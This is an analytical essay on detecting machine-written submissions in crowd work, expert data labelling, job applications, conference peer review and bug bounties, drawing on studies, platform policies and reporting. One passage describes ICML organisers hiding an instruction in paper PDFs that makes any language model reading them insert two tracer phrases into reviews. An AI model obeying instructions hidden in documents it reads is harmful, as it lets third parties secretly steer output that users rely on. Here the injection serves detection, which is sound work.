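A model also appears to fail when it answers correctly but the answer key is wrong. Suppose a requester has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 2% of them with wrong keys, and a model answers 90% correctly whether or not the key is right. The requester keeps only the questions on which the model disagrees with the key. The model got 98 of these wrong, and the key is wrong on another 18, so about 16% of the selected questions have wrong keys. If the model's accuracy rises to 98%, half of the selected questions have wrong keys.

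Humanity's Last Exam is a test of very hard academic questions, described by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and others (2026) in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the test had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. If each answer key in a ten-question test had a 16% chance of being wrong, an expert who is right 90% of the time would be marked right on at least seven questions only about 82% of the time.

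A requester should therefore have specialists answer each selected question without seeing the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) looked for bad keys by reviewing every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two errors in a high-school statistics exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, lists subtler defects to look for, such as missing conditions, questions with several valid answers, and answers that later results have overturned.

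A known-answer question meant to identify experts has to require their expertise, as well as being hard for models. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of questions written to make models fail, counting objects and reading text in images were among the tasks on which models were least accurate, and people found these tasks easiest. A requester could use a blurred photograph of a medicine label to catch workers who copy answers from a model, but a layperson would pass too. To identify a pharmacist, the question has to require knowledge of drugs. Workers will also learn to spot known-answer questions if every one is an unusual puzzle, so the requester needs ordinary-looking cases in which the obvious answer is wrong.

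### Asking the same question twice

Questions about preferences often have no correct answer to check against. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, suggest asking each worker a random subset of the questions twice and checking whether the answers match. They assume that a worker considers a share *a* of the questions carefully and answers the rest by tossing a coin.

Comparing a worker's answers with a specialist's works poorly here because careful people also disagree. If 90% of people prefer the first of two answers, a careful worker and a typical specialist agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a worker who tosses a coin. If only 60% prefer it, they agree just 52% of the time. The careful worker's advantage over the coin toss is a sixteenth as large, so the requester needs roughly 256 times as many checks to estimate *a* equally precisely.

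Liu and colleagues used four real sets of preferences to calculate how many answers a specialist would have to check to tell a fully careful worker from one who is careful 80% or 90% of the time. On three of the sets, even an ideal test needed between 100 and 500 checks. They note that if someone labels 1,000 comparisons a week, specialists would have to check several hundred of them, and the company might as well pay the specialists to do the labelling.

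A worker's second answer comes from the same person, so other people's tastes don't matter. If a careful worker changes her mind on a share *d*/2 of the questions, her two answers match with probability

½ + *a*(1 − *d*)/2.

With *d* = 0.1, a fully careful worker gives the same answer to a repeated question 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of the questions does so 86% of the time. In calculations based on the real data, re-asking usually needed fewer questions than specialist checks, especially where preferences were evenly divided. Liu and colleagues didn't test re-asking on workers, so how often careful people change their minds remains an assumption.

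They also found that paying in proportion to the share of matching answers works better than paying a bonus for reaching a pass mark. The company's loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, a rate no other contract improves on. Going from 25 repeated questions to 100 therefore removes 75% of the loss, compared with 58% under the bonus.

All of this depends on careless answers being random. But a model tends to repeat its answers, so a copyist's answers aren't random. In the running example, two copied answers match 90.5% of the time, so a requester using the formula would conclude that the copyist considers 90% of the questions carefully. If he saves his first answer and submits it again, he looks more consistent than any honest worker. Someone who always chooses the first option also gets a perfect consistency score. Repeating questions can identify people who are tired or guessing, but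 paying for consistency gives everyone else another reason to copy.

### Replacing questions as they age

A known-answer question loses its value when models learn to answer it. In the table of pass rates, if the average accuracy of the copyists' models on the test rises from 30% to 60%, the copyists' pass rate rises from 1% to 38%. The experts' results stay the same, so they don't reveal the change.

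Keeping the questions secret provides only limited protection. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 tests of AI systems and looked for features that predict when a test stops distinguishing the best models from one another. A test's age and size were strong predictors, but keeping its questions private made little difference. A question that never leaks can still become easy as models get better at the subject.

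Questions can also leak. Each copyist who pastes one into a chatbot sends it to an AI company, and workers can share questions with each other. Suppose a requester has 100 golden questions and shows each worker ten at random. Twenty workers who pool their questions will have seen about 88 of the golden ones. If each ordinary question goes to only a few people, the questions that many of the twenty received are probably golden. With 1,000 golden questions, the same twenty workers would have seen about 18% of them. Repeating some ordinary questions just as often would also make the golden ones harder to pick out.

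A requester can monitor both kinds of ageing by running the whole test many times on each of several current models before each round and calculating how often a copyist would pass. With ten questions and a pass mark of seven, the requester should start replacing questions well before the models' average accuracy reaches 50%, because at that accuracy about one copyist in six would pass. The calculated pass rate is a lower limit if a copyist has a better model than the requester does.

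New questions can come from unpublished cases, such as a hospital's old prescriptions with known outcomes or a law firm's files on settled disputes. These resemble the ordinary work because they come from it. The requester still has to find cases that models get wrong, remove personal details and have specialists confirm the answers.

Another source is questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how a pending appeal will end. The requester collects the workers' answers now and scores them when the result arrives. Workers can't look up the result beforehand, although a good model may still predict it. Once the result is public, a chatbot with web search can find it, so each question can usually be used for only one round. *UQ* (2025) similarly gives models unsolved questions and asks human experts to judge the answers afterwards. The experts could judge answers to 91 of the 144 questions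 that had passed an automatic screen, and most of the models' answers were wrong.

The requester can also alter a familiar case so that the standard answer no longer applies. For example, a patient with failing kidneys often needs a lower dose of a drug, but may need an extra dose just after dialysis, which can remove the drug from the blood. A model trained on many versions of the standard case may still give the standard answer, but strong models often won't, so the requester has to test this. The requester also needs a specialist to answer the altered version from scratch, because a small change can make a clear case ambiguous.

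## Observing the work and questioning the worker

Known-answer questions test what a worker submits, and a good enough model can pass them. A requester who needs to know where an answer came from has to watch the work or question the worker. Both cost money and intrude on honest people, so it matters how many workers copy. In the running example, copying paid better once the share of other workers who copied reached about 7% under ordinary correlated agreement, or 68% under the conditioned rule. Estimates of the share of workers who copy in practice range from below 7% to well above 68%.

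### How common copying is

The best-known early estimate comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked MTurk workers to write summaries. They used keystroke records and a program that classifies text as human- or machine-written to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They noted that summarising suits these models unusually well, so the figure might not apply to other tasks.

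A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the rate of model use at around 30% when workers had no instructions about models. Asking them not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. But workers who were asked not to use a model wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords.

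These figures are now out of date, since both the models and people's habits have changed. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a more typical survey in July and August 2025, asking 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy. Their software recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected a participant of using a model if that person copied survey text and also pasted in at least ten words of outside text, pasted at least once for every open question, or admitted using a model.

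By this standard, 4 of the 50 participants (8%) on Prolific, a recruitment platform for researchers, had used a model, compared with 41 of the 49 (83.7%) on MTurk. Because the samples are small, the plausible range is roughly 3% to 19% for Prolific and 71% to 91% for MTurk. The MTurk participants may also not have been 49 different people, because two-fifths of them had closely related internet addresses, while no one on Prolific did.

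A larger study from the same summer supports the Prolific figure. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the length of each answer with the participant's keystroke count. About 9% of the 928 people on Prolific submitted text they had apparently not typed, despite measures to deter them. Some of it may have come from another person instead of a chatbot.

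A 2026 study funded by Prolific seems to contradict both. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it found likely non-human text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The second version of the study's abstract, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, reports 10 platforms in 13 samples and a range of 11% to 16% for MTurk.

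The figures differ mainly because this study looked for bots, programs that fill in a whole survey by themselves, whereas the earlier studies looked for people who use a model. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* also treats these as separate problems. A pharmacist who pastes in a chatbot's answer is a real person, so a test for bots should let her through. The Prolific-funded study also found signs of people using a model, mostly on open-ended or difficult questions, and describes this as consistent with earlier research. For a requester who buys expertise, 8% or 9% is therefore a better starting point than 1%, although a survey about drones is very different from a batch of prescriptions.

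Andrew Gordon, the study's lead author, concluded that most of the flagged responses came from simple scripts like those that have troubled online surveys for decades. The flagged responses scored poorly on consistency, comprehension and honesty, whereas real chatbots that the researchers ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

The political scientist Sean Westwood, who showed in 2025 that an AI system could complete surveys undetected, declined to take part in the study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the result, and that nobody can verify the study's claims because the company hasn't given outside researchers access to its detection tool. Two of the authors, including Gordon, work for Prolific.

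The company reports 100% accuracy in internal testing (Gordon 2026, *Authenticity checks*). Retraction Watch reports that, in one test, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 people. That result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. False alarms would do little to weaken the study's main conclusion, because they would only mean that there were even fewer bots. The conclusion would fail if the tool missed bots unlike the five in the test, and outsiders cannot check whether it does.

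A blind trial could settle the matter. DeLuca (2026) describes a design in which researchers at MIT mix 500 people with 500 AI agents, and companies that sell detection tools have to tell them apart.

Researchers who hire online workers often notice copying, but their impressions don't show how common it is. Of the 100 respondents to Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had collected free-text answers, 44 had seen machine-written ones. Among those with over five years' experience, 60% had. Each of them might have seen one such answer or many, and others may have missed them. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of it.

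### What records of the work reveal

Paste records identified most of the people suspected of copying answers in Xu and Malkin's study. A single paste is weak evidence, since 30.7% of responses involved some copying or pasting, and a person may have drafted an answer in another program. Copying the question out and pasting a long passage back in is much harder to explain innocently. Paste records miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer or uses software that enters text another way.

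Asking people directly helped on only one platform. All 150 Prolific participants denied using a model, including five whose paste records suggested they had. On MTurk, 19 of 49 people admitted it, but the paste records had already pointed to 17 of them. Some of the 19 may have ticked a box at random, but that would also be a reason to discard their answers.

Two people also read the responses and judged which ones a model had written. They cleared 11 of the 46 participants whom the other evidence implicated, and suspected 6 whom it didn't. Xu and Malkin attribute this fairly good result to how little effort current users make to hide their use of a model. Expert answers would be harder to judge, because human specialists, like models, write long, polished text that covers every consideration.

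Other signals did worse. Counting how often people left the survey page classified 79.9% of participants correctly, but trusting everyone would have been correct for 76.9%. Speed may even be misleading. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen machine-written answers, 28 had treated unusually fast work as a sign of them. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference could be due to chance.

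Open questions with no wrong answer looked more promising. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspects named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. A requester can put such a question to several chatbots beforehand and see which answers they give most often. These answers will change as companies release new models, so the comparisons won't stay useful for long.

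Only 67.4% of the respondents suspected of using a model passed the survey's multiple-choice comprehension check, against 90.9% of the others, even though three current chatbots all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin think that people who used a model for the written questions may have carelessly clicked through the multiple-choice ones themselves.

The gap may instead reflect the difference between the platforms, since nearly all the suspects (41 of 46) came from MTurk and nearly all the others (145 of 153) came from Prolific. Either way, the check was a poor way to find copyists, because 31 of the 46 suspects passed it and 14 of the 29 people who failed it were not suspects.

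In the keystroke study on Prolific, by contrast, people who seemed to have outsourced their answers outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations, although their questionnaire answers were less consistent. A requester who kept the best performers would have favoured the people who seemed to have outsourced.

The weakness of all these comparisons is that nobody knew for certain who had used a model. Xu and Malkin measured one kind of evidence against another. In an earlier pilot, they told 88 students whether to use a model, but the students behaved differently from real online workers.

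#### Preventing copying instead of recording it

Blocking copy and paste makes copying more difficult, but it doesn't make people put more effort into their answers. When Xu and Malkin tried it with 51 people on MTurk, 29.4% of the responses were poor, such as "yes" in reply to a question that asked for an explanation. At least 27.5% still seemed to come from a language model, and 13.7% had no keystroke record, possibly because the participants had disabled the recording.

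The fall from 83.7% to 27.5% probably overstates the effect. Blocking pasting also removed the paste records, so Xu and Malkin had to judge these responses by other evidence, and 27.5% is only a minimum. They recommend allowing people to paste and recording when they do. Blocking deprives a requester of its best evidence and inconveniences people who have good reasons to draft their answers elsewhere.

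Asking participants not to use AI takes little effort. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to promise not to, the number suspected of using it fell from four to none, which could easily be chance in groups of that size. A longer survey didn't seem to encourage copying, since only one of 50 participants was suspected in a ten-minute version.

Requests had a clearer effect on browser agents, AI programs that can operate web pages for a user. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents on their survey 270 times. When the survey asked for answers without AI, the agents completed it in only 7 of 90 attempts. Across all versions of the survey, they completed it 63 times, and in 61 of those they disclosed that an AI was involved. These were default products with simple instructions, so someone determined to deceive might get a different result.

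### What reports from paid contractors can show

Experts who produce training data have more to lose than survey participants if they are caught copying machine-written answers, because they earn more and often want further work. Copying also saves them more time, since each task may take an hour instead of a minute. No comparable study has measured how many of them copy, and the evidence comes from journalists' interviews and leaked documents.

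According to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), OpenAI's contractors read a real request to ChatGPT, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and criticise several replies. OpenAI pays them for a human reaction, which it doesn't get if a contractor asks a chatbot to do the work.

Later that month, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying such contractors had dismissed several of them for using AI. One contractor said they saw people use AI and lose their jobs for it "all the time". Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of Cox's sources had worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately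 removes anyone it confirms has done so.

Other contractors review the work and look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, characteristic punctuation and very quick completion. Under their written instructions, they must judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue, and they may not use AI detection programs because these "are not reliable". Reviewers may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation.

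New Scientist also interviewed AI trainers in 2026. In passages that the forum user Infrapink reposted, a worker called Alice feels no guilt about using ChatGPT and thinks only careless people get caught. Another worker, Bob, used AI illicitly while working for the training platform Outlier, which later promoted him to search screenshots of other workers' desktops for signs that they were doing the same. He recalled that managers wavered between mildly tolerating AI use and banning it outright.

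These accounts show that copying happens in expert work, that companies punish it, and that some people escape punishment, but they can't show how common copying is. Suppose a project has 10,000 contractors and dismisses 200 of them for using AI. That would happen if 2% copied and reviewers caught them all, if 40% copied and reviewers caught one in twenty, or if nobody copied and reviewers wrongly accused one contractor in fifty.

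The choice of sources adds to the uncertainty, because people who talk to a reporter may have stronger grievances or more interesting stories than their colleagues. Alice may be right that only careless people get caught, but she knows mainly about her own case. To estimate a rate, a company could investigate a random sample of finished tasks thoroughly and publish the results, including how often its investigators disagreed.

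A judgment also isn't necessarily useful just because a human made it. Another contractor told Cox about rating model answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst, partly to sabotage the training. A perfect recording of this person's screen would show a human working without a chatbot, so questions with known answers are a better way to find such people.

### False accusations

How much a requester should trust a suspicion of copying depends on how common copying is. Suppose a check flags 90% of copyists and 5% of honest workers. If 8% of 1,000 workers copy, as Xu and Malkin's figure for Prolific suggests, the check flags 72 copyists and 46 honest workers, so about 39% of the flags are wrong. If 84% copy, as on MTurk, it flags 756 copyists and 8 honest workers, so about 1% are wrong.

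A check too weak to justify an accusation can still measure how common copying is. Suppose a check flags 90% of workers who copy and 5% of those who don't. If it flags 11.8% of all workers, the requester can calculate the share who copied as (11.8% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 8%, without knowing which individuals did. Veselovsky and colleagues used their text classifier to make this general kind of estimate. But the error rates for a requester's own workers are hard to know, because a classifier that works on students' summaries may do much worse on pharmacists' notes.

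Researchers have already mistaken people for machines. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* revisits a Prolific dataset in which its authors had suspected bots because of the pattern of response times. Another researcher, Chetverikov, convinced them that such patterns weren't enough to show that bots had responded. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* criticises a study for treating failed attention checks as proof of bots, since inattentive people fail them too.

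Of the 44 researchers who had found machine-written answers, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and 7 withheld payment. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that such penalties are often based on unreliable signals. Xu and Malkin told participants that admitting to AI use wouldn't affect their pay, and paid everyone. Researchers who only need clean data can do the same and discard suspicious answers. A company that pays thousands of dollars for a batch of expert work has more reason to investigate.

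The instructions that Cox saw forbid reviewers from telling a contractor why they suspect AI, because the explanation would help people hide their use of it. That is a reasonable way to protect the method, but an honest contractor can't answer an accusation without knowing its grounds. The company could have a second reviewer examine the evidence without knowing the first one's conclusion, or let the contractor redo some of the work.

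False alarms are likely to affect some people more than others. Dictation software, for example, can enter whole sentences with few or no keystrokes, so dictated text can look much like text from a chatbot or browser agent. Someone writing in a second language may rely on a translation program. Six respondents to Velutharambath and colleagues' survey mentioned help for non-native speakers as an acceptable use of models. Requesters can ask about such tools at the start and record the answers, so that they don't later mistake the use of these tools for cheating.

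### Checking identity and watching the screen

A requester that needs better evidence can pay for stronger checks, which differ in what they can establish.

| Check | What it can establish | Cost | Likely errors | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and licence | The account belongs to a qualified person | Low, mostly once | Someone else uses the account | Identity documents, sometimes a face scan |
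| Screen monitoring | What appeared on one screen | Low per hour, plus reviews | Misses help from elsewhere, misreads innocent activity | Lasts as long as the work does |
| Live questions | Whether the person understands the answer | A specialist's time | Nervous experts fail, knowledgeable copyists pass | A short conversation |
| Supervised session | Who produced one batch of answers | A supervisor's time and scheduling | Unfamiliar conditions lower performance | Close, but brief |

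Many platforms already check identity. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, lists "bank-grade ID verification" and over 50 screening checks among the company's measures. These make it harder for one person to run many accounts, a possible problem on MTurk, where many participants had related addresses. But AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. A buyer can work under the name of someone who passed the check. In the keystroke study, the suspects were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, which might also mean that some were working under someone else's name.

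The requester can ask for a new face check at the start of each session. This makes a borrowed account less convenient to use, but it doesn't show whether the right person is copying machine-written answers. For a licensed profession, the requester can look up the person's name in a public register, which is easy and less intrusive but has the same limit.

Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, monitors workers' screens on some projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the platform's August 2026 notice about the monitoring. The software takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. The screenshots can include other browser tabs, notifications and private information about third parties. According to the notice, the software doesn't capture webcam images, microphone audio or keystrokes that don't appear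 on the screen.

In severe cases, Outlier may suspend an account or withhold payment because of what software detects in a single picture, so even a tiny error rate matters. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks produces about 120,000 pictures. If the software misread only one innocent picture in 100,000, and its errors were independent, that worker would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A person should therefore look at the picture, and at those around it, before the company imposes a penalty.

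Monitoring can also protect an honest worker, since a recording of someone working through a case is good evidence against an accusation. Scale deletes ordinary pictures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. This reduces the intrusion, but a contractor accused a month later has lost the evidence.

In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed complaints in four European countries on behalf of Outlier contributors. The complaints concern identity checks, unanswered requests for personal data, and web trackers whose records could allegedly be used to reconstruct a work session. Scale denies the allegations, and regulators have not found any wrongdoing. The trackers are separate from the screen monitoring, so the limits in the monitoring notice may not apply to them.

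Workers who refuse screen monitoring can still take other projects, but not the paid sessions that require it. In Europe, Scale's notice cites "legitimate interests" rather than consent as the legal basis for monitoring. Under European privacy law, this ground requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. A requester would find monitoring easier to justify for a few high-stakes tasks than for every hour of routine work. The requester also has to protect any patient or client information that the monitoring captures.

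Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording only as a last resort, and say people could still get round it. They also suggest that platforms offer locked browsers like those some universities use for remote exams. They tested neither method. A locked browser may also block the drug database a pharmacist would normally consult, so the requester would be measuring her memory instead of her professional judgment.

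### Asking the worker to explain

A requester can instead ask for a short conversation soon after the work. In the kidney case, the requester might ask a pharmacist which test result worried her most, and whether she would change the dose if the patient started dialysis. Someone who only pasted the question into a chatbot has to work out the answers on the spot.

None of the studies of contractors or survey participants cited here tested such conversations, so their error rates are unknown. Suppose that 95% of experts who did the work can explain it satisfactorily, as can 20% of laymen who copied. Of the ten people who answered the kidney question, four are honest specialists and six are copyists. If the copyists are laymen, an average of 3.8 honest specialists and 1.2 copyists pass, so 76% of those who pass did the work.

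The check is much weaker if the copyists are specialists who were too busy to do the work. They know enough to defend a plausible answer, so perhaps 75% of them would pass. On average, 4.5 copyists would then pass alongside the 3.8 honest specialists, so fewer than half of those who pass would have done the work. A conversation about the subject mainly tests ability. To test whether the person did the work, the requester has to ask about details of the particular case, such as a contradiction between two pages of the patient's file, before an honest expert forgets them.

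A conversation is a good way to follow up a weaker suspicion. In the earlier example, a check flagged 72 copyists and 46 honest people among 1,000 workers. If the requester talks to all 118 and the copyists are laymen, about 58 copyists and 2 honest people fail. About 4% of those who fail both checks are innocent, compared with 39% of those who failed the first. This assumes that the errors in the two checks are unrelated. But they may not be, because someone who struggles with English may write in a way that looks suspicious and also find the conversation difficult.

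Random conversations can deter copying even if they are rare. Suppose a batch of 40 answers pays $1,200, and copying saves a worker $400 worth of effort. A layman who copies fails a conversation 80% of the time, and an honest expert fails 5% of the time. If workers who fail lose only the payment for the batch, the requester has to question 44% of workers for honest work to pay better than copying. If they also lose $6,000 worth of future work, questioning 7.4% is enough. At $100 per conversation, that adds about $7 to the average cost of a batch.

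The requester would have to question 28% of workers to deter specialists who copy, since they fail only 25% of conversations. If the requester questions 7.4% of workers, an honest expert has a one in 270 chance of being questioned and failing in any one batch, but a 17% chance over 50 batches. Failure should therefore lead to a further check instead of immediate dismissal, although a milder penalty also deters less.

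A model can suggest answers during a live call, so a call doesn't guarantee that the worker is speaking without help. Meeting in person reduces this risk but costs more and excludes people who live far away. An oral examination is a longer, more formal version of the same check. It makes sense before a large contract, since the requester can spread its cost over many batches, but it gives little evidence of who does the work afterwards.

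Spoken questions can also be unfair to people who are deaf, stammer, become very anxious or think more slowly in a second language. A requester buying drug advice has no reason to test how fluently someone speaks. It can offer an interpreter, extra time or a supervised typed conversation, and should mark only the substance. Having two examiners mark the same conversation separately would show how much the result depends on the examiner.

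### Comparing supervised and unsupervised work

Supervision gives more direct evidence about effort than conversation does. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend considering laboratory studies or supervised online sessions when human origin is crucial and other measures aren't enough. One of their respondents preferred a small in-house group and random checks of its work. Such arrangements give up the main advantages of online recruitment, speed and access to many different people, so they suit a requester that needs ten kidney specialists better than one that needs 10,000 opinions.

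Watching all the work is expensive, but a requester can watch some of it and compare the rest against it. In the running example, an honest worker agrees with the requester's machine answer on 66% of questions and a copyist on 90.5%. Suppose the requester randomly divides 80 questions between a supervised session and unsupervised work at home. If the worker's agreement with the machine rises from 66% in the session to 90.5% at home, the increase is about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

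This method compares each specialist's answers across settings, so it can expose one who knows the subject but copies at home. It doesn't penalise a specialist who often agrees with the machine only because both are usually right. But it needs more data if the worker copies only some answers. If the worker copies half, the requester needs about 107 questions in each setting before the expected increase reaches two standard errors.

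The two settings also have to be similar. A pharmacist who has her usual reference books only at home may be more accurate there, and so agree more often with an accurate machine without consulting it. Supervision may also make her nervous and worsen her work. The requester should allow the same books, software and disability aids in both settings, and give her a practice session first. If her agreement with the machine still rises sharply at home, the requester can question her about a few of the answers she gave there before deciding whether to trust the rest.

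## What happened to open calls for applications, reviews and bug reports

A requester can supervise ten kidney specialists, but not everyone who answers an open call. Employers let anyone apply for a job, conferences let anyone submit papers and recruit thousands of people to review them, and software projects let anyone report a bug. Someone then has to read what arrives. The reading was manageable when a plausible submission took so long to write that people with little to offer rarely bothered. Language models have reduced the time it takes to write a submission much more than the time it takes to read one.

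### Job applications

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. They compared applications from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the submission, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. They then had a language model score the resulting proposals on nine criteria. Five were specific to the job, such as whether the worker understood its goal, and these counted double. The other four were general, such as clear English and relevant experience. A proposal scored zero on the job-specific criteria if it was more than 96% identical to another by the same worker.

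Before ChatGPT, a worker who spent longer than usual on a proposal got a higher mark for it. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a mark one standard deviation higher improved her chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26. After ChatGPT, the same increase helped only as much as a $15 cut, and a high mark no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer got lower marks.

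To estimate how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. Each worker knows her ability and her cost of doing the job, and chooses what price to bid and how much effort to put into her proposal. Effort is easier for able workers, so they write better proposals on average, though chance also affects quality. Employers weigh the price against the ability they infer from the proposal.

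Nobody can observe ability or costs directly, so both are inferred from what people did. The data show how often each combination of price and effort won a job, and the model assumes that workers knew these odds. A worker's choices then imply what she expected the job to cost her and how burdensome she found the effort. By these estimates, employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th. The marks had a correlation of 0.55 with ability, while everything else employers could see about a worker, including reputation on the platform, explained about 3% of the variation in ability.

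Galdin and Silbert then removed the proposals from the model, so that workers competed only on price and visible record. The top fifth of workers by ability win 19% fewer jobs and the bottom fifth win 14% more, partly because able workers tend to have higher costs and can't bid as low. Wages fall by 5%. Workers bear most of the loss, while employers end up about as well off as before because they pay less for less able workers.

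This simulation assumes that proposals carry no information. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines 5.8 million applications over eight months to study the effects of the AI tool the platform introduced in April 2023. It measures how closely each letter's wording matched the job post, and finds that the tool helped weak writers most. The correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 52%. Experienced employers adjusted more than inexperienced ones. Employers also paid more attention to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%.

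Yet Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the letters still carried some information, the data end five months after the launch, and completion is a crude measure of work quality. But if Galdin and Silbert are right that visible records are such a poor guide to ability, employers who rely on reputation can't recover much of what they used to learn from the letters. Relying on reputation also makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

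Most workers submitted the tool's drafts with little or no editing, but spending one standard deviation longer on editing raised a worker's chance of an offer by 0.29 percentage points, about two-thirds of the average chance for applications drafted with the tool. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) cites an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues in which AI could make evaluation more or less accurate, depending on how it changed the applications of people with different expertise. So AI doesn't always make applications less informative, though it did on Freelancer.com.

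### Peer reviews

The machine learning conference ICLR (2026) collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people. Pangram, a company that sells AI detection software, classified 21% of them as entirely machine-written and found some use of AI in more than half. Its software classified none of the human-written reviews from 2022 as entirely machine-written, which suggests few false alarms. However, people's writing may have changed since then, and Pangram benefits if conferences think they need a detector.

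ICLR let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In November 2025, it threatened to reject the papers of reviewers who posted false claims or invented references. It was more lenient with most machine-written reviews because it didn't want to punish people who had judged a paper themselves and used a model for the wording. ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs, the researchers who oversee the reviewing, which reviews both had marked as entirely machine-written. The chairs were to treat this as one sign of poor quality. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews will lose their place in the reviewer pool.

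ICML, another machine learning conference, had two policies for reviewers in 2026. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the second policy had to work under the first. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught reviewers who broke the ban. They hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any language model that read it to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

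The organisers found that 506 reviewers had used a model for 795 reviews after agreeing not to. They deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers. A person checked every case, and the organisers put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001. This is much stronger evidence than a detector score based on writing style.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but this doesn't show that ICML had far fewer machine-written reviews than ICLR, because the check covered only reviewers under the ban and mainly caught those who gave a model the PDF and pasted in its answer. The method was also public for almost the whole review period, so reviewers who knew about it could remove the instruction or the phrases.

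Neither conference's count measures the quality of the machine-written reviews. ICML's *LLM Policy* describes an experiment that could help. The organisers use random assignment to compare outcomes under the two policies.

NeurIPS (2026) required authors in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, to write the text themselves and use AI only for light editing. The organisers used Pangram's detector to reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total. For another 123, they asked for a version history showing that the ideas predated the AI edits. The organisers argue that a machine-written paper "externalises the cost" of checking it, so authors who use AI heavily should carry the burden of proof.

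### Bug reports

Most phones, cars and televisions contain curl, a free program and software library for transferring data. From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated on his blog that by July 2025 about 20% of reports were worthless and machine-written (daniel.haxx.se, 2025). Only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities.

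Stenberg tried several remedies. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

*High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) reports that by April the worthless submissions had stopped and 15% to 16% of reports were genuine vulnerabilities, slightly above the level before the flood. Nearly all reporters used AI. Maintainers of around thirty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

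Better models probably explain much of this improvement, but ending the payments may have helped too, because it removed the reason to send in guesses. The two changes came within a few months of each other, so curl's figures don't show how much each contributed. *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* (Financial Times, 2026) reports that submissions to HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, rose by 76% in the year to March, while the valid share stayed at 25%. That period ended just as curl's reports were improving, so it may have missed most of the effect of newer models.

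A higher share of valid reports didn't reduce the maintainers' work. In mid-2025, curl received about two reports a week, of which 1.9 on average weren't vulnerabilities. By late May 2026, it received more than one a day, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). If 15% of those were valid, about six a week were not. A valid report also takes longer to handle than an invalid one, because maintainers have to write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation.

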